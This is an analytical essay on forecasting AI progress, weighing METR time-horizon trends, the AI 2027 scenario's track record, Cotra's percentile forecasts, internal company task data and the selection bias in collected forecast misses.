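A simple scoring rule helps show how strong the claim is. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance to everything that sounds absurd, and their score is the product of the probabilities they gave to what actually happened. Saying 50% every time would score higher only if at least 15% of the absurd-sounding things happened. If 10% of them happen, then over ten predictions, saying 1% scores about nine times higher than saying 50%, but saying 10% scores about four times higher than saying 1%. A sense of absurdity can therefore be useful evidence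 and still lead to probabilities that are much too low.

### Recent misses in both directions

AI forecasts from the last few years provide a rough test of whether people trust fast trends too little or too much:

| Expectation | Outcome | Trust in fast progress |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters in 2022: about a 2% chance that AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | AI reached it in July 2025 | Too little |
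| Ge and colleagues' single S-curve: time horizons level off at about 4 hours | About 12 hours in February 2026 | Too little |
| Cotra in January 2026: a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year | About 12 hours in February | Probably too little |
| Arguments for very fast progress in 2025: a 50% horizon of 8 hours by August | 2 hours 17 minutes | Too much |
| *AI 2027*: an 80% horizon of 4 hours by the end of 2025 | About April 2026 | Too much |
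| *AI 2027*: 85% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench by the end of August 2025 | About 75% in August | Too much |

Cotra's forecast is the most useful of these because she published percentiles. The trend since 2019 implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised that to 24 because recent growth might be faster. Her 80th percentile was about 40 hours. She put most of her weight on the slower of two possible trends, without dismissing any result as absurd.

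Two weeks later METR published its new doubling times. Starting from 4.8 hours in late November 2025, METR's first estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, they give these horizons for the end of 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon | Position in Cotra's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days | 20 hours | a little below the median |
| 131 days | 40 hours | the 80th percentile |
| 89 days | 110 hours | far above the 80th percentile |

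If the upper part of her distribution followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, her forecast implied a less than 1% chance of a horizon above 110 hours. Within two months, in March, she saw the result for Claude Opus 4.6 and guessed that AI would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, which her forecast had given almost no probability.

She had other evidence besides the 12-hour estimate. METR's tests included 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, including four that it solved reliably. AI agents had also built a web browser and a C compiler, precisely specified projects that would have taken people weeks or months.

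Her original median could still be right if, as Lee warned, the apparent acceleration is a statistical artifact. If METR's noise-corrected figure of 7.6 hours for Opus 4.6 is correct and the doubling time has returned to 196 days, the horizon will be 24 hours at the end of 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, it will reach 34 hours by then, even starting from METR's lowest estimate of 5.3 hours. METR may never be able to settle this, because such long horizons are so hard to measure.

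Cotra also suggests that a huge time horizon may be less remarkable than it sounds. A one-hour debugging task is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a team can easily divide a month-long project, and a year-long one is mostly a collection of shorter tasks. An AI that reliably completes 80-hour tasks might therefore be able to make progress on projects of any length. She doubts that dividing projects this way will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project precisely enough could take two months. But if it mostly works, a horizon of thousands of hours may require only slightly more ability than one of 80 hours.

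The forecast about the Olympiad comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. AI experts gave the event about a 9% chance and did somewhat better than superforecasters in the tournament. An event with a 2% chance sometimes happens, so one miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting. Todd's later comparison also found that AI experts did better than superforecasters, but both tests cover a period of unusually fast progress. The tournament's questions about much more advanced AI have no answers yet.

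METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had nearly doubled, and thezvi notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Six weeks earlier, though, Anthropic's technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

People also underestimate steady trends outside AI. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how United Nations forecasters kept predicting that falling birth rates would level off, and official energy forecasters kept predicting that growth in solar power would stall, yet both trends continued for years. But the essay also mentions the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. Nobody could have told these cases apart by asking how strange it would be for the trend to continue.

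### The steep curves that came in late

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported METR's August 2025 results for GPT-5, including an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. A commenter pointed out that the superexponential line in *AI 2027* required 4 hours by the end of the year, and called the gap strong evidence against the curve. Another commenter noted that SWE-bench scores had risen from about 64% to 75% since the scenario came out, when it had predicted they would be about to reach 85%. The actual gain was roughly half the predicted one.

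The commenters were right that the scenario was too fast. AI reached the 4-hour level in April 2026, with Claude Mythos Preview. That was a year after the scenario came out, rather than the predicted eight or nine months, so progress on this measure ran at about 70% of the predicted pace. The comparison is rough because METR enlarged its test in the meantime. Still, someone who rejected the curve in August 2025 because it was ten times higher than the latest measurement would have rejected a forecast that was only about four months too early.

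In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that reality was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, which put events two to five months behind after 16 months. The project said its largest error was its forecast of public attention to AI. The Chinese government also had not consolidated the country's AI projects as the scenario described. In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that, by METR's estimate, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the scenario.

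These grades are better than many readers of *AI 2027* would have predicted, but the project graded its own work, and the result depends on which measures are chosen and how they are averaged. A more basic problem is that the grades so far cover only the early part of the curve, where it differs least from an exponential, while the scenario's most extreme events come in 2027. An extrapolation can do well early and still fail later, as the 1960 population formula did. The compute forecasts of 2018 failed sooner, because spending never followed the trend they tested.

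ryan_greenblatt had found the arguments for an 8-hour horizon by August 2025 reasonably compelling. They relied on a prediction that companies would scale up reinforcement learning very quickly and get much larger training runs to work. By August the companies had done both, but without the very large jumps in ability that he had thought possible. GPT-5 was 1.8 doublings short of 8 hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 passed that level about six months later if METR's main estimate is right. He had expected too much progress in 2025, but his forecast of a modest speed-up from AI in 2026 was apparently too low, since METR's estimate for Anthropic was well above it.

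### Time horizons on real work

The strongest recent evidence against extrapolated horizons comes from records of work inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) included monthly success rates for AI agents on internal research tasks of different lengths. OpenAI updated these figures in November, and Google published a similar chart for a single period. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* uses these data to calculate 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam adjusted the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

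The Epoch Capabilities Index implies horizons of about 6 and 9 hours. The original *AI 2027* forecast is more than 100 times too long. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania cites Naam's comparison as a reason to be wary of capability charts and prefers to judge AI by market indicators.

Real work is harder than METR's tasks. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin lists several differences that METR itself acknowledges: a computer can score every task automatically, no task involves working with other people or AI agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few punish mistakes. Marcus adds that succeeding half the time is a low standard.

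Part of the gap comes from how METR measures task length, as Naam accepts. METR times a generally skilled programmer who is new to the task, and an expert who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might count as 160 minutes on METR's scale. This would reduce the gap to a factor of about 3 at OpenAI and 4 at Google, or at most two doublings, which take eight months at the recent rate. But ten is the highest estimate of the speed difference, so the remaining gap could be larger.

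The choice of milestone matters too. A forecaster who says that the Automated Coder needs a one-year horizon on METR's tasks may have chosen such a long horizon to allow for the messiness of real work, in which case a constant gap between those tasks and real work doesn't change the date. *AI 2027* said that it was using METR's lengths and that real tasks might differ significantly. Naam's figures are much stronger evidence against reading a 9-hour horizon as the ability to do a day of an employee's work.

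Growth is more important than the size of the gap. The next table shows the wait until AI has an 80% horizon of one work-month (167 hours):

| Starting horizon | Doubling time | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours, inferred from the ECI | 4 months | 17 months |
| 16 minutes, from OpenAI's data | 4 months | 37 months |
| 16 minutes, from OpenAI's data | 8 months (invented) | 6 years |

The slow growth on OpenAI's own tasks from June to October is therefore the more serious part of Naam's case. If it continues, AI will reach the milestones for real work years later than forecast.

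Four months is a short period, though, and the tasks may have changed during it. METR gives every AI model the same tasks, whereas OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, the researchers gave their agents more complex and longer-running tasks over the course of 2026, and measured success rates still generally rose. If people hand over harder work as AI improves, even within the same range of task lengths, success rates will rise more slowly than ability. OpenAI could test this by running older models on a sample of its recent tasks.

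An AI with a low 80% horizon can still have a large effect on research. If a researcher can check a result in five minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time on a two-hour task saves a lot of work. The 80% horizon measures how long the AI can work unsupervised with few failures, which matters most for milestones that require AI to work without any people.

Naam's comparison is better evidence than a feeling that the forecasts are absurd. It tests a specific assumption, that success on benchmarks carries over to real work, against data that would have looked different if the assumption were true. A forecaster can use it to adjust the starting horizon or the growth rate without guessing how often absurd things happen.

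### Why these cases don't give a base rate

The table of recent misses contains three forecasts with too little trust in fast progress and three with too much. Six forecasts are too few to show that implausible extrapolations come true about half the time. Even if they were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share with too little trust would run from 12% to 88%.

People write about forecasts that failed in interesting ways, so the recorded examples are not a random sample, and the resulting bias can be large. Suppose forecasters made 100 extrapolations that sounded implausible, and 10 came true. A writer who wants to show that scepticism fails might remember 8 of those 10 and only 4 of the 90 that did not, and would conclude that two-thirds of implausible extrapolations were right. Another writer, who collects failed predictions of doom, might remember 1 of the 10 and 30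 of the 90, and would conclude that only 3% were right. The essay on Astral Codex Ten is a collection of the first kind, since it presents its examples as a "Hall of Fame" of people who expected trends to flatten too soon.

The cases also overlap. All three forecasts that trusted extrapolation too little missed the same burst of progress, and two of those that trusted it too much come from a single scenario. The six misses may therefore be only as informative as three independent ones. In most cases, nobody recorded how implausible the outcome seemed beforehand, so it is impossible to tell whether events the forecasters considered 2% likely happened 2% of the time.

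Forecasters can measure their own calibration by writing down each result they find implausible, with a probability, before they know the answer. Even twenty entries at 2% would be useful. If none comes true, that outcome is about five times as likely if the real rate is 2% as it is if the rate is 10%. If two come true, the ratio is reversed, and exactly one is about equally likely at either rate. In the invented example, changing the probability from 2% to 10% changes the conclusion from the model being probably flawed to it being probably sound. To get twenty answers within a year or two, the forecaster has to log predictions about the next few months, such as a benchmark score or a company's spending.
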